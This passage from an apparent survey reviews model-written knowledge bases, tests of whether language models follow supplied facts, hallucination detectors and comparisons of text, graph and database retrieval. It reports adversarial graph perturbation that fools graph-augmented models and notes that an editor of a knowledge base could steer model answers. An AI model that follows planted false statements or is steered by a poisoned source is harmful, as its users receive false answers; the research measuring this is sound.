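| GPTKB, 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 31%, plus 61% plausible | $3,500 |
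| GPTKB v1.5, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 75.5% | $14,136 |
| GPTKB 2.0, 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 94.5% | $6,992 |

GPTKB 2.0 cost about two hundredths of a cent per statement, while Cyc cost between six and seven dollars. The GPTKB figure covers only model usage fees, not the researchers' time or the cost of training the models. Cyc's rules are also much harder to write than a triple about where someone was born.

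The accuracy figures are harder to compare. Crowd workers judged the commonsense triples from their own experience, while the GPTKB teams looked for evidence on the web. The grading also changed between versions of GPTKB. The share of statements graded false went from 7% to 19.5% and then to 2%, although each version used a stronger model than the last. The first version's graders saw only a few search results per triple and marked most triples as merely plausible. The 94.5% figure comes from a human check of 200 triples, though an automated check of 1,000 gave 92.8%. In a preliminary trial that left out the descriptions of the subjects, the team rated only 83.5% of GPT-5.1's triples true.

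There is better evidence that stronger models write better knowledge bases. In 2024 Hu and colleagues applied the same web check to similar numbers of entries from three models. It confirmed 38% of triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o.

Newer projects have made the method cheaper and easier to use. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes about a million encyclopedia articles written mainly by GPT-5-mini, at a total cost of around $3,500. When a small language model graded the articles against Wikipedia, their factual precision was 98.6%, slightly above the 97.3% for Grokipedia, another AI-written encyclopedia. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool, released in November 2026, that lets anyone extract a knowledge base on a chosen topic from a chosen model. The largest run, on Germany, took just over six days and produced 223,237 triples. Separating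 and merging entries remains difficult, and only 78% of the merges the researchers checked were right.

### Whether a model's own statements can correct it

The case against is that a model that believes something false will write it into the knowledge base and later retrieve it. In the formula for grounded error, k equals e on the questions that the base covers, so consulting it gains nothing. Hu and colleagues say that GPTKB 2.0 inherits its model's errors and outdated beliefs and gives no sources for its statements. They describe it as an approximation of what the model believes rather than a standard of truth.

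Filtering does not answer this objection, although it let West and colleagues raise the accepted share from 78.5% to 96.4%. The critic corrected no statements and only selected those that GPT-3 had mostly got right already. Letting GPT-3 look up answers in the filtered collection would therefore help little on the questions it covers and not at all on the rest. Going by the raters' percentages, the strictest version of the filter also kept only 2.4 million of the roughly 5.1 million acceptable triples.

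A system could use the critic to separate reliable statements from doubtful ones, then answer from the reliable ones and decline otherwise. The filtered statements also make good training material. West and colleagues trained a much smaller model on them, and raters accepted 87.5% of what it wrote about new events, compared with 73.3% for GPT-3 and 81.5% for an equivalent model trained on the human-written triples. So statements from one model can improve another, at least when the selection draws on people's judgements.

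A strong model could likewise write a knowledge base for a weaker one. The weaker model should benefit wherever the strong model is wrong less often. Searching the base would take little compute and return the same answer every time, whereas a model's answers often vary. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, even the runs that gave similar numbers of facts shared only about two-thirds of them on average.

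Writing a model's beliefs down also allows checks that are impossible while they are stored only in its weights. A short database query finds the marriages recorded for only one spouse. Giordano and colleagues noticed that a model called GPT-6-Luna placed the two wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near the bottom, when they are near the top. A person could correct that entry, and any model that consulted the knowledge base would then have the right answer. But the correction would depend on that person, and finding such errors across 38 million statements is the laborious work that model-written bases were supposed to avoid.

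Outside evidence is scarcest for obscure facts, which are also where models most need help. About 37% of the entries in GPTKB 2.0 have no counterpart in Wikidata. Hu and colleagues searched the web for these entries and confirmed that 90.5% existed, compared with 96% of entries overall. They found no evidence for another 4.6% of these entries.

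## Tampering tests of whether a model uses the knowledge it is given

Even an accurate and complete knowledge base is useless if the model's answers do not depend on it. Higher test scores after someone connects a knowledge base do not prove that the model uses it, because the connection usually brings other changes, such as extra training or a longer input. Researchers therefore tamper with the knowledge by replacing true statements with scrambled or false ones, then run the same questions again with everything else unchanged. If the scores stay high, the knowledge did not raise them. If the answers change to match the false statements, the model is using the knowledge it was given. The model's uptake, the u in the formula for grounded error, is how often this happens.

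### How an early graph-assisted model worked

Around 2020, several teams joined ConceptNet to small language models such as BERT to answer multiple-choice questions. *QA-GNN* (2021) describes a well-known example. Suppose the question is where a child would sit at a desk, and one of the options is "classroom". The program works as follows:

1. It finds the words in the question and the option that ConceptNet contains, such as "child", "desk" and "classroom".
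2. It extracts the part of the graph that joins them, including links such as (child, AtLocation, classroom).
3. It adds a node for the question as a whole, and a language model scores how relevant every other node is to the question.
4. A graph neural network, which represents each node as a list of numbers, repeatedly updates each list using those of the node's neighbours.
5. A final layer combines the result with the language model's reading of the text and gives the option a score.

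The program does this for every option and picks the one with the highest score. The builders hoped that step 4 was reasoning along chains of facts. In a pilot study, they trained the system to answer logical queries on a graph, and it did much better than a language model alone. But a network that can follow links when trained to do so may still rely on a shortcut for ordinary questions.

### Scrambling ConceptNet

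Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested two models of this family, called RN and MHGRN. They trained each model with the true graph, froze it, and then altered the graph in five ways:

- They swapped relations between randomly chosen links.
- They replaced relations with the least plausible alternative.
- They reattached one end of each link to a concept that had not been its neighbour.
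- They deleted all but ten links.
- They trained another program to choose replacement relations that made little sense but kept the scores high.

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| True | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
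| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Least plausible relations | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Links reattached | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| All but ten links deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Relations chosen by a trained program | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |

On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the graph seemed to add five or six points. Almost all of that gain remained when the researchers deleted nearly every link, so ConceptNet's facts cannot have produced it. More than half remained even when they replaced the graph's contribution with zeros. Some of the gain probably came from training with the extra components, and some may have been luck, since the test has only 500 questions.

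On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, whose questions are based on ConceptNet, simple scrambling wiped out the whole gain. Raman and colleagues' conclusion that heavy scrambling has little or no effect on performance is too strong for this dataset. Only the graph from the trained program kept any of the gain, and it lost nearly half. That program was also rewarded for right answers, so it could search for nonsense that happened to push the model towards them.

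The builders of such models had also explained a model's answers by pointing to the paths it weighted most heavily. Three people rated the usefulness of some of these paths for questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. The average rating was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the graph was true or scrambled. The raters agreed with each other only slightly, but scores this low give little support to the explanations.

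A year later, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, replaced the graph network with a very simple one that does little more than count connections. It beat all the earlier graph networks on both datasets. Counting can help because the right option tends to have more connections to the words in the question, but it requires no chain of reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that unlabelled word associations helped question-answering models about as much as ConceptNet's labelled links.

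These results come from an older generation of small models that received the graph as lists of numbers. Most current systems put the triples into the prompt as text, but some build on the older approach. Pirrò (2026), in *The Graph Language*, reports that one such system, which uses ConceptNet, averages 85.3% on four multiple-choice tests, compared with 78.2% for the same language model after ordinary training without the graph. The reported experiments vary how the system searches the graph, but none scrambles it, so the facts in it may not account for the whole difference.

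### Swapping the graph given to a current model

The closest modern equivalent is *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026), which tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions with 50 Wikidata triples each. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely an answer matches the right one. When the models were told to use only the supplied facts, swapping in another question's triples cut the average score from 0.579 to 0.005. When they could also use their own knowledge, the same swap cut it from 0.627 to 0.231.

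In a narrower test on four models, Canedo kept the triples that lead to the answer and replaced all the others, about half the total, with irrelevant ones. The score changed by only 0.003. These models evidently picked out the useful triples, unlike the older models on OpenBookQA.

The large falls in score do not show that the models believed the wrong triples, because swapping the graph also removed the right facts, and the new triples were about unrelated subjects. Under the strict instruction, the models scored near zero mainly because they declined to answer. Under the looser instruction, they scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. To measure whether models adopt wrong information, a researcher has to supply a source that contains a definite wrong answer.

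### How often models follow a false statement

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, did this with a single false sentence. For 450 questions, mostly about films and books, the prompt stated a false answer as fact, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (it was Gus Trikonis). In a second version, the model answered first and then saw the false sentence, presented as a new source that disagreed. A third version used 100 of the questions and told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

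| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | After its own answer, best-known third | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 41% |

The last column counts all 100 questions. The paper's headline figures, 6% to 71%, appear to exclude answers that matched neither source. When told instead to use only the document, every model that followed either source followed the document.

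Uptake therefore varies with the instruction, from about 5% to nearly 100% for Claude and GPT-5.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept following the document even after committing to its own answer, but it could ignore the document when told to.

Many of these answers are reasonable. Without the sentence, the models got only 40% to 62% of the questions right, and anyone who does not know who directed an obscure film may believe a document that names someone. Following a false source is a clearer fault when the model knows the right answer, so *MisleadQA* (2026) counts only questions that a model answers correctly unaided. Across six models, a false passage produced the intended wrong answer on 75% of these questions.

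True passages that did not apply to the case misled the models 29% of the time. OLMo-2-13B accounts for much of that, and the other five models ranged from 16% to 26%. Retrieving a default such as "birds fly" from a commonsense knowledge base may therefore worsen a model's answer to a question about a penguin.

Familiar facts are harder to override with supplied text, as the table shows. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that facts that change over time or that people dispute are even harder to override, and that these properties predict resistance better than popularity does. This is awkward for a knowledge base, because models most need correcting on facts that change. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a Wikidata entry, but most of those questions concerned facts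 that never change.

Cyc consists mainly of general rules, and models follow false rules too. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 3,500 prompts that each taught a false rule through several worked examples, hinted that it was, for example, somebody's personal theory, and then asked for the real answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real answer 50% of the time and followed the false rule 40% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the rule 82% of the time, and four other recent models followed it 50% to 57% of the time. Among Qwen3 models, the larger ones were better at learning from examples in general but slightly worse at resisting the false rules.

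### When the instruction is to check the source

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to check what it reads. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this on questions about news events, each with a true passage, a false one and one that lacked the answer. The Baseline prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and give the answer it believed when the two conflicted. The Verify prompt told it to assess the passage's reliability, then answer from the passage or abstain.

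On events from before the models' training ended, Verify made things worse in both directions:

| Model | False answer adopted, Baseline | False answer adopted, Verify | Right with a true passage, Baseline | Right with a true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
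| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

One question was about the name of a caucus that two members of Congress tried to form in 2021. Under Baseline, o4-mini gave the right name whichever passage it read. Under Verify, it accepted "Freedom First Caucus" from the false passage but abstained when a true passage gave the correct name, America First Caucus.

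But Verify combines an instruction to check the passage with one to prefer it over the model's own knowledge. In a separate comparison on recent events, Lai and Huang found that models adopted false answers more often when told to prefer the passage without checking it, and less often when the check was added. A different prompt, which warned that passages might mislead and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the right answers that Verify had displaced. When the passages were true, it changed accuracy by less than one point. This prompt works well for older events, but a model has no knowledge of its own about events after its training.

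### Detecting answers that depart from the graph

Models can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct graph. In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people check the output of three systems that retrieve triples before answering. On average, 29.65% of the responses contained a statement that was false or that the triples did not support. In one example, the model had to name a business conference sponsored by a company called PLS Inc. The triples identified MarketMakers as one, but the model chose Dealmakers Expo, another event the company sponsored, because the name sounded business-focused.

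Zhu and colleagues' detector, LUCID, uses the language model's attention scores, which indicate how strongly each part of the answer draws on each triple. It combines these with the similarity between each relation and the question, and a small graph network then estimates the chance of a hallucination. Its accuracy was between 66% and 79% across nine combinations of system and dataset, averaging about 73%. That is only slightly above the 70% or so that labelling every answer hallucination-free would achieve at the average hallucination rate. LUCID is better at ranking answers. Given one response with a hallucination and one without, it rated the first as riskier between 72% and 81% of the time. Zhu and colleagues used it to pass risky answers from a small model to a large one, and got nearly the large model's accuracy for less than half its cost.

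KG-Guard does not need access to a model's internals. Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *KG-Guard*, take the retrieved graph, mark the entities in the question and the ones the model gave as answers, and train a graph network to label each answer right or wrong. They report F1, a score that combines how many wrong answers the detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct:

| Dataset | KG-Guard | Calling every answer wrong |
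|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 82.0 | 65.9 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 87.4 | 83.5 |
| PUGG (in Polish) | 84.3 | 83.5 |

The improvement is large only on WebQSP. On the other two datasets, over 71% of the answers were wrong, so a detector that flagged every answer would score well. When Sawczyn and colleagues told the language model which answers KG-Guard had flagged and let it revise them, the quality of its answers rose by 13 to 14.5 points on all three datasets. Some of that gain may come just from asking the model again.

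KG-Guard counts any answer outside the dataset's accepted list as a hallucination. The label is the same whether the model ignored the graph, misread it or received a graph that lacked the right answer. Both detectors may also miss errors in the graph itself, since a false answer that follows a false triple may look well supported.

### The cost of high uptake when the source is wrong

When a source is wrong more often than the model, the model makes more errors the more often it follows the source. Suppose a source is wrong 7.5% of the time, the share of ConceptNet's commonsense statements that raters rejected. A model that alone gets 3% of the questions the source covers wrong, and follows the source on 98% of them, will get 7.4% wrong.

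A single figure for uptake also doesn't show whether the model follows right statements more often than wrong ones, which matters most. On the older news events, GPT-5.1 answered 78% of the questions correctly with no passage. Under the Baseline prompt, it answered 92.3% correctly with a true passage and at most 57.3% with a false one. As a rough estimate, passages would therefore stop helping once about 41% of them were false, or sooner. A curated source should have far fewer errors than that, so high uptake is useful for facts the model often gets wrong. For facts the model already knows, the gain is too small to justify the risk of following a false passage. Under the Verify prompt, GPT-5.1 got only 62.5% right even with true passages, which is worse than it did with none.

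Canedo warns that when uptake is high, someone who can edit a knowledge base could steer a model's answers without putting anything suspicious in the prompt. The study included no attacker, so it does not show how easy this would be.

### Planted errors and ordinary use

In most of these tests, every question comes with a planted error. Ordinary users' questions do not, so estimating how many false answers people receive requires knowing how often the source is wrong as well as the uptake rate. The planted errors are also unusually clean, typically a single assertive sentence or a fluent news-style passage, whereas a working assistant may retrieve several sources that disagree and may be able to search again. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier research in which findings from artificial conflicts did not reliably hold in real retrieval systems. The wording of the instruction also affects results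 so much that a result from one prompt is a poor guide to a product that uses another.

Measurement can distort the results too. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that many researchers rewrite a passage when they change its facts, which can also change its structure and difficulty. It avoids this by filling the same templates with real and invented facts. The choice of grader can also affect the results. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn true and false triples into sentences, then used other models to rate how faithful the sentences were on a scale from 1 to 5. False triples lowered the rating by only 0.05 with the grader that agreed better with people, but by 0.18 with another. The larger drop could have been mistaken for evidence that models resist false input. Models do sometimes resist it, as when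 Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote 1620, the correct year.

Finally, a model can depend heavily on a source and give worse answers because of it. In Canedo's study, only 16 of the 43 hardest questions came with triples that contained the answer. Across all 43, models that had to use only the triples scored 0.270, while the same models scored 0.427 when they answered from their own knowledge.

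## Controlled comparisons of retrieval from text, graphs and databases

Researchers test whether a source improves a model's answers overall by giving one model the same questions with no source and then with passages of text, a graph or a database. How much a source can help depends on how often the model is wrong without one.

### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Version 1.1 has 3,000 open-answer questions on subjects including law, health, business and software engineering. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models have to answer without a search engine or any other tool.

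Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals and partial answers. A rate of 50% therefore means that when a model fails to give a fully correct answer, it gives a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers are false. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions the model did not get fully right gives its unaided error, the e in the formula for grounded error.

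The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) with the company's overall scores, which are the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Some figures are calculated from the others and may be off by a point or two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
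| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of the four, but also the most false ones. Newer models do not always hallucinate less. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50% in October, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

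Suppose the models always followed a source that covered every question and was wrong 5% of the time. Fable 5.1's wrong answers would fall from 22% to 5%. Argon's would rise from 2% to 5%, but its right answers would also rise, from 48% to 95%.

These rates are higher than people would see in ordinary use. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the test in October, it removed the questions that had become too easy to show differences between models.

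### One question and four methods

Pirrò uses the question of which American presidents were sons of presidents. Answering it requires joining two facts about the same person, that he was president and that his father was too. The right answer is John Quincy Adams and George W. Bush.

A current model will almost certainly answer this question correctly without a source, because the question is famous. If asked about the mayors of a small town, it might invent a plausible pair of names.

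The usual way to add text is retrieval-augmented generation, a name that Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. It works as follows:

1. A program cuts a collection of documents into passages, typically a few hundred words long.
2. A second model turns each passage into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way and picks the passages with the closest numbers, perhaps five of them.
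4. The language model reads the question and the passages and writes an answer.

Text retrieval works if one passage mentions that Bush was the second son to follow his father to the presidency, after Adams. Otherwise, the model has to make the connection from separate passages about sons and fathers. Five passages can't cover all 45 presidents, and the search can't identify which presidents matter, because a passage about Adams's childhood may not look much like the question.

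Think-on-Graph, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead has the model explore an existing knowledge graph one link at a time. The program starts from whatever is named in the question, here the office of president. It prompts the model to choose promising relations, follows them, and then prompts the model to choose which of the people or things reached are worth keeping. It repeats these steps until the model judges that it has enough information to answer.

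This method's weakness is that it discards candidates early. Following "held the position of president" backwards leads to 45 people, and at that point the program has no way to tell which of them had presidential fathers. If it keeps only three, it will probably lose both right answers before it has checked anyone's father. *Foresight-over-Graph* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a singer's songs, only one of which won a particular award. Once the search has dropped that song, later steps cannot recover it.

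GraphRAG, which Edge and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, builds its graph from documents, so nobody has to curate one. A language model lists the people, places and things in each passage and how they are related. The program merges entries that share a name and groups those that are closely linked, and the model summarizes each group. For a specific question, the program collects the entries, links and passages around the names that match the question. For a broad question, such as what the main themes of the documents are, the model answers from the summaries.

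The merging can introduce errors. Many documents call both President George H. W. Bush and his son "George Bush", and if the program merges the two men into one entry, the graph will list George Bush as his own father.

The fourth method is to have the model write a query for a database and let ordinary software run it. With Wikidata, the query amounts to three conditions that must hold together:

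- the person held the position of President of the United States
- the person has a father
- the father held the position of President of the United States

The software checks these conditions for every person in the database, so it discards nobody early and returns both presidents. Pirrò's own system ends by choosing a single entry, so the worked example returns only Bush.

A model can write a query that runs but answers the wrong question. If the query selects the father instead of the son, the database returns John Adams and George H. W. Bush. Wikidata also uses codes instead of names, such as P22 for "father", and a wrong code produces a valid query for the wrong information. Wang and colleagues describe a system that avoids this by looking up the codes in the graph and inserting them into the model's query. If Wikidata had no entry for a president's father, the results would omit that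 president without warning.

### The same documents as passages and as a graph

Comparing GraphRAG with ordinary text retrieval nearly isolates the effect of structure, because both use the same documents. The comparison does not test the effect of human curation, since a language model writes the graph.

GraphRAG's original evaluation made it look much better. Edge and colleagues used two collections, podcast transcripts and news articles, each of a million tokens or more, and asked 125 broad questions about each. A language model compared pairs of answers and judged GraphRAG's more comprehensive in 72% to 83% of the comparisons on the podcasts. But these questions had no right answers, so the result does not show whether GraphRAG makes fewer false statements. A long, detailed answer can seem comprehensive even if the details are false.

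In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025), Zeng and colleagues argued that many of the questions in such evaluations had little to do with the documents and that the judges were biased. After correcting for both problems, they found that the gains of three GraphRAG methods were much more moderate than earlier papers had reported.

Han and colleagues ran a more useful test the same year in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*. They gave the same Llama models standard sets of questions with known answers and varied only how the system retrieved the evidence. Plain retrieval did better on questions about a single detail, while GraphRAG did better on questions that join facts from several places. Using both improved results further. They also found that only about two-thirds of the right answers appeared anywhere in a graph that a model had extracted from the text, which likely explains some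 of GraphRAG's failures. When a language model compared pairs of summaries, swapping their order could change which one it preferred.

Xiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, also from 2025, using novels and medical guidelines. Plain retrieval matched or beat the graph methods for looking up facts, but the graph methods were better for summaries and for questions that required connecting scattered facts. Because the two teams used different documents, their agreement about where the graph helps is better evidence than either result alone.

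The graph also takes a lot of time and computing resources. Wang and colleagues collect figures from other researchers' work. Edge and colleagues needed 281 minutes to process a million tokens, roughly eight novels, and another team measured 10 to 20 times the resource use of ordinary retrieval. Most systems must also rebuild the whole graph when the documents change. One newer method cuts the time to build a graph by over 77% by extracting the relations without a language model, and another cuts the time for updates by 95%. Answering can be slow too, since some methods for selecting part of a dense graph take more than 600 seconds.

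Plain retrieval is the better choice for a collection that changes daily and mostly gets simple questions, because it is at least as accurate as GraphRAG and costs less. GraphRAG is easier to justify when the documents rarely change and people ask questions that span several of them.

### Searching a graph that people built

Reported gains are larger in experiments with existing graphs. Most of these experiments use Freebase, a volunteer-edited graph of general facts that Google shut down in 2016, and two sets of questions based on it. WebQSP contains fairly simple questions that people typed into a search engine. ComplexWebQuestions contains harder versions of these questions, with added conditions or steps.

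Hong and colleagues compared GPT-4o with and without Freebase. The table shows how often its top answer on WebQSP was right.

| What GPT-4o had | Right |
|---|---|
| The question only | 58.2% |
| The question and some worked examples | 64.1% |
| The question and an instruction to reason in steps | 66.1% |
| Part of Freebase, chosen by a method called SubgraphRAG | 84.7% |
| Part of Freebase, chosen by Hong and colleagues' own method | 89.7% |

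Their method tries to avoid dropping the right path. It first expands the graph up to three links from the starting point, discarding only links that score very low for relevance to the question. It then passes information from the far end back towards the start, so that a song linked to the right award scores higher than the other songs, and uses the new scores to make a much stricter cut. On ComplexWebQuestions, GPT-4o got 80.2% right with the full method and 68.4% without the backward step. The model and the graph were the same in both cases, so the difference of nearly 12 points came from how the program searched. In the formula, this mostly affects coverage, because a fact in the graph doesn't help if the search never reaches it.

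Hong and colleagues' method also made fewer language model calls than Think-on-Graph, averaging 2.3 per question on WebQSP and 2.8 on ComplexWebQuestions, compared with 15.9 and 22.6. It needed fewer calls because a small trained program did most of the searching.

Some of the 24-point gap between 66.1% and 89.7% may come from the small program's training rather than from Freebase's facts. Hong and colleagues trained it on other questions from the same two sets, with the correct paths through Freebase marked, so it could learn what kinds of question the sets contain and which relations usually lead to the accepted answer. GPT-4o on its own had at most a few examples.

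Think-on-Graph gave a correct answer to 82.6% of the WebQSP questions without such training, so training cannot be the whole explanation. But that result is for GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o, and a response was scored as correct if it contained a correct answer anywhere.

### Wrong answers in the question sets

Many of the official answers are wrong, which is a bigger problem. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025), Zhang and colleagues hand-checked samples from 16 popular sets of graph questions. On average, only 57% of the entries were factually correct, with 52% for WebQSP and about 49% for ComplexWebQuestions. Some answers were false, incomplete or out of date, and some questions were too vague to have a definite answer.

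If 48% of WebQSP's entries are faulty, a system that scores 89.7% must have matched faulty entries on at least 38% of all the questions. Some of these matches are harmless. If the official list leaves out one of a film's three stars, a system that names one of the other two is still right. But when the official answer is false or out of date, a system that repeats it is still marked correct.

This favours systems that use Freebase, because the official answers also came from Freebase. If a question asks who runs a company, and that person has changed since Freebase closed, a model that gives the current name is marked wrong, while one that copies the old name from Freebase is marked right. An experiment that takes its answers from the source it is testing cannot detect errors in that source.

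The WebQSP scores are therefore poor estimates of how much a graph reduces false answers. They are more useful for comparing two ways of searching the same graph, such as with and without the backward step, because both are scored against the same faulty answers.

Zhang and colleagues then built a new set of about 10,000 questions from Wikidata and checked each answer. Graph-search systems did only modestly better on it than a language model alone, but GPT-4o did far better when the researchers gave it the exact triples that supported the answer. Having the right facts therefore still helps on the checked questions, but much of the reported benefit of automatic graph search disappears, at least for the systems they tried.

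### Queries on biomedical databases

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani, 2026) tested database queries on five graphs in November 2026. The graphs included DrugBank, which covers medicines, and NeuroSynth, which links psychological terms to brain regions. Language models helped build one of the five.

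Each of five models answered 150 questions twice, first directly and then by writing a query that the program used to get the answer from the database. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the official ones, first without and then with the database.

| Model | One fact (50 questions) | Several linked facts (70) | Broader reasoning (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92 → 95 | 80 → 88 | 78 → 85 |
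| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 88 → 90 | 68 → 72 | 65 → 70 |
| Llama 3 | 85 → 88 | 55 → 55 | 52 → 50 |
| Qwen | 83 → 86 | 54 → 54 | 50 → 48 |
| BioGPT | 78 → 80 | 40 → 45 | 38 → 42 |

GPT-5.1 gained most on the questions that involved several linked facts, where a database should help most. Llama 3 and Qwen gained nothing on those questions and did slightly worse on the broader ones. The official answers came from the same databases the models queried, so every error with the database was an error in writing the query or using its result. Llama 3 and Qwen made such errors as often as they made errors when they answered from memory.

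Most of the faulty queries ran without an error message. BioGPT wrote valid queries 89% of the time, but only 63% of its queries returned the right result. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 96% and 91%. With a weaker model, a successful run was therefore little evidence that the answer was right.

The program also recorded an empty answer, which counted as wrong, whenever a query was invalid. It could easily have let the model answer from memory instead. 13% of Llama 3's queries were invalid. Llama 3 got about 64% of all the questions right from memory, so this fallback could have added up to eight points to its score, though probably fewer, because the questions that produced invalid queries were probably harder than average. Combining database queries with answers from memory would have made the database look considerably better for weak models.

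The database raised GPT-5.1's average time per question slightly, from 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, and the other models slowed down by a similar proportion.

GPT-5.1's gain of eight points amounts to about six questions out of 70, so part of it may be luck. With 50 questions, each is worth two points, so no single run can score 95%. The scores must be rounded or averaged over several runs.

Sarabadani and colleagues also conclude that using the graphs reduced hallucination in every model. But they tabulate hallucination rates only for the models answering alone, from 7% for GPT-5.1 to 30% for BioGPT. They define a hallucination as a claim that is not in the graph, so an answer copied from the graph can't count as one, even if it came from a faulty query and is the wrong answer to the question. The accuracy figures are better evidence, but they support only the narrower conclusion that the database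 helped the models that could write good queries.

### A company database with and without a vocabulary

The best-known evidence for graphs in business is the 2023 paper *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs on Large Language Model's Accuracy for Question Answering on Enterprise SQL Databases*. Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob wrote it while working at data.world, which sold a data catalogue built on a knowledge graph, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

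One experiment tested GPT-4 on questions about an insurance company's data, such as its policies and claims. In one condition, GPT-4 received the definitions of the database's tables and wrote queries in SQL, the standard language for such databases. In the other, it received an ontology that described the business in ordinary terms and wrote queries for a knowledge graph version of the same data. It got about 17% of the questions right with the tables and 54% with the graph. On questions involving the most complicated parts of the database, it got none right with the tables and over a third with the graph.

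GPT-4 gained a description, written by people, of what the data meant. The facts were identical in both conditions, so the comparison does not measure the value of adding facts. In a large company database, the link between a customer and a claim may run through several tables with obscure names, whereas an ontology can state that a policy holder makes a claim. Writing such statements is close to what Cyc's ontologists did, though on a much smaller scale and for one company's records.

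It is less clear how much of the benefit required a graph, because the SQL condition had no equivalent explanation of the tables. Adding one in plain English might have closed much of the gap. The comparison also leaves out the work of writing the ontology and connecting it to the tables, which someone has to redo for each database.

*Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, a 2024 follow-up by Allemang and Sequeda, also used the ontology to check each query before running it. If a query asked for the claims made by a policy, but the ontology defined claims as made by people, the program sent the model a description of the error and had it try again. This raised the share of questions answered correctly to about 72%. The system gave up on another 8% and answered the remaining 20% incorrectly. The checks caught valid queries with the wrong meaning, the same kind of error that the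 weaker models made in the biomedical test.

The gap between the two conditions may be much smaller today, because GPT-4, a good model in 2023, is weak by current standards. GPT-5.1 wrote correct queries for 91% of the biomedical questions, and current models write code even better. Obscure table names are still a problem for any model, because the model's training text doesn't explain what the names in a private database mean.

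### DataGemma and Data Commons

Google's DataGemma connects a language model to Data Commons, which brings together over 200 billion public statistics from census offices, health agencies and similar bodies. R. V. Guha, who started Data Commons at Google, had helped to lead Cyc from 1987 to 1994. Cyc's staff wrote general rules that nobody had written down, while Data Commons organises numbers that public agencies had already collected.

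Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, including Guha, described DataGemma in *Knowing When to Ask* in 2024. They tried two designs with Gemma, Google's family of small open models. The first fetches statistics while the model is writing:

1. The researchers train Gemma to write a short question for Data Commons next to every statistic it produces.
2. A program matches the question to a particular statistic, place and date.
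3. The program retrieves the figure, which can then replace Gemma's own.

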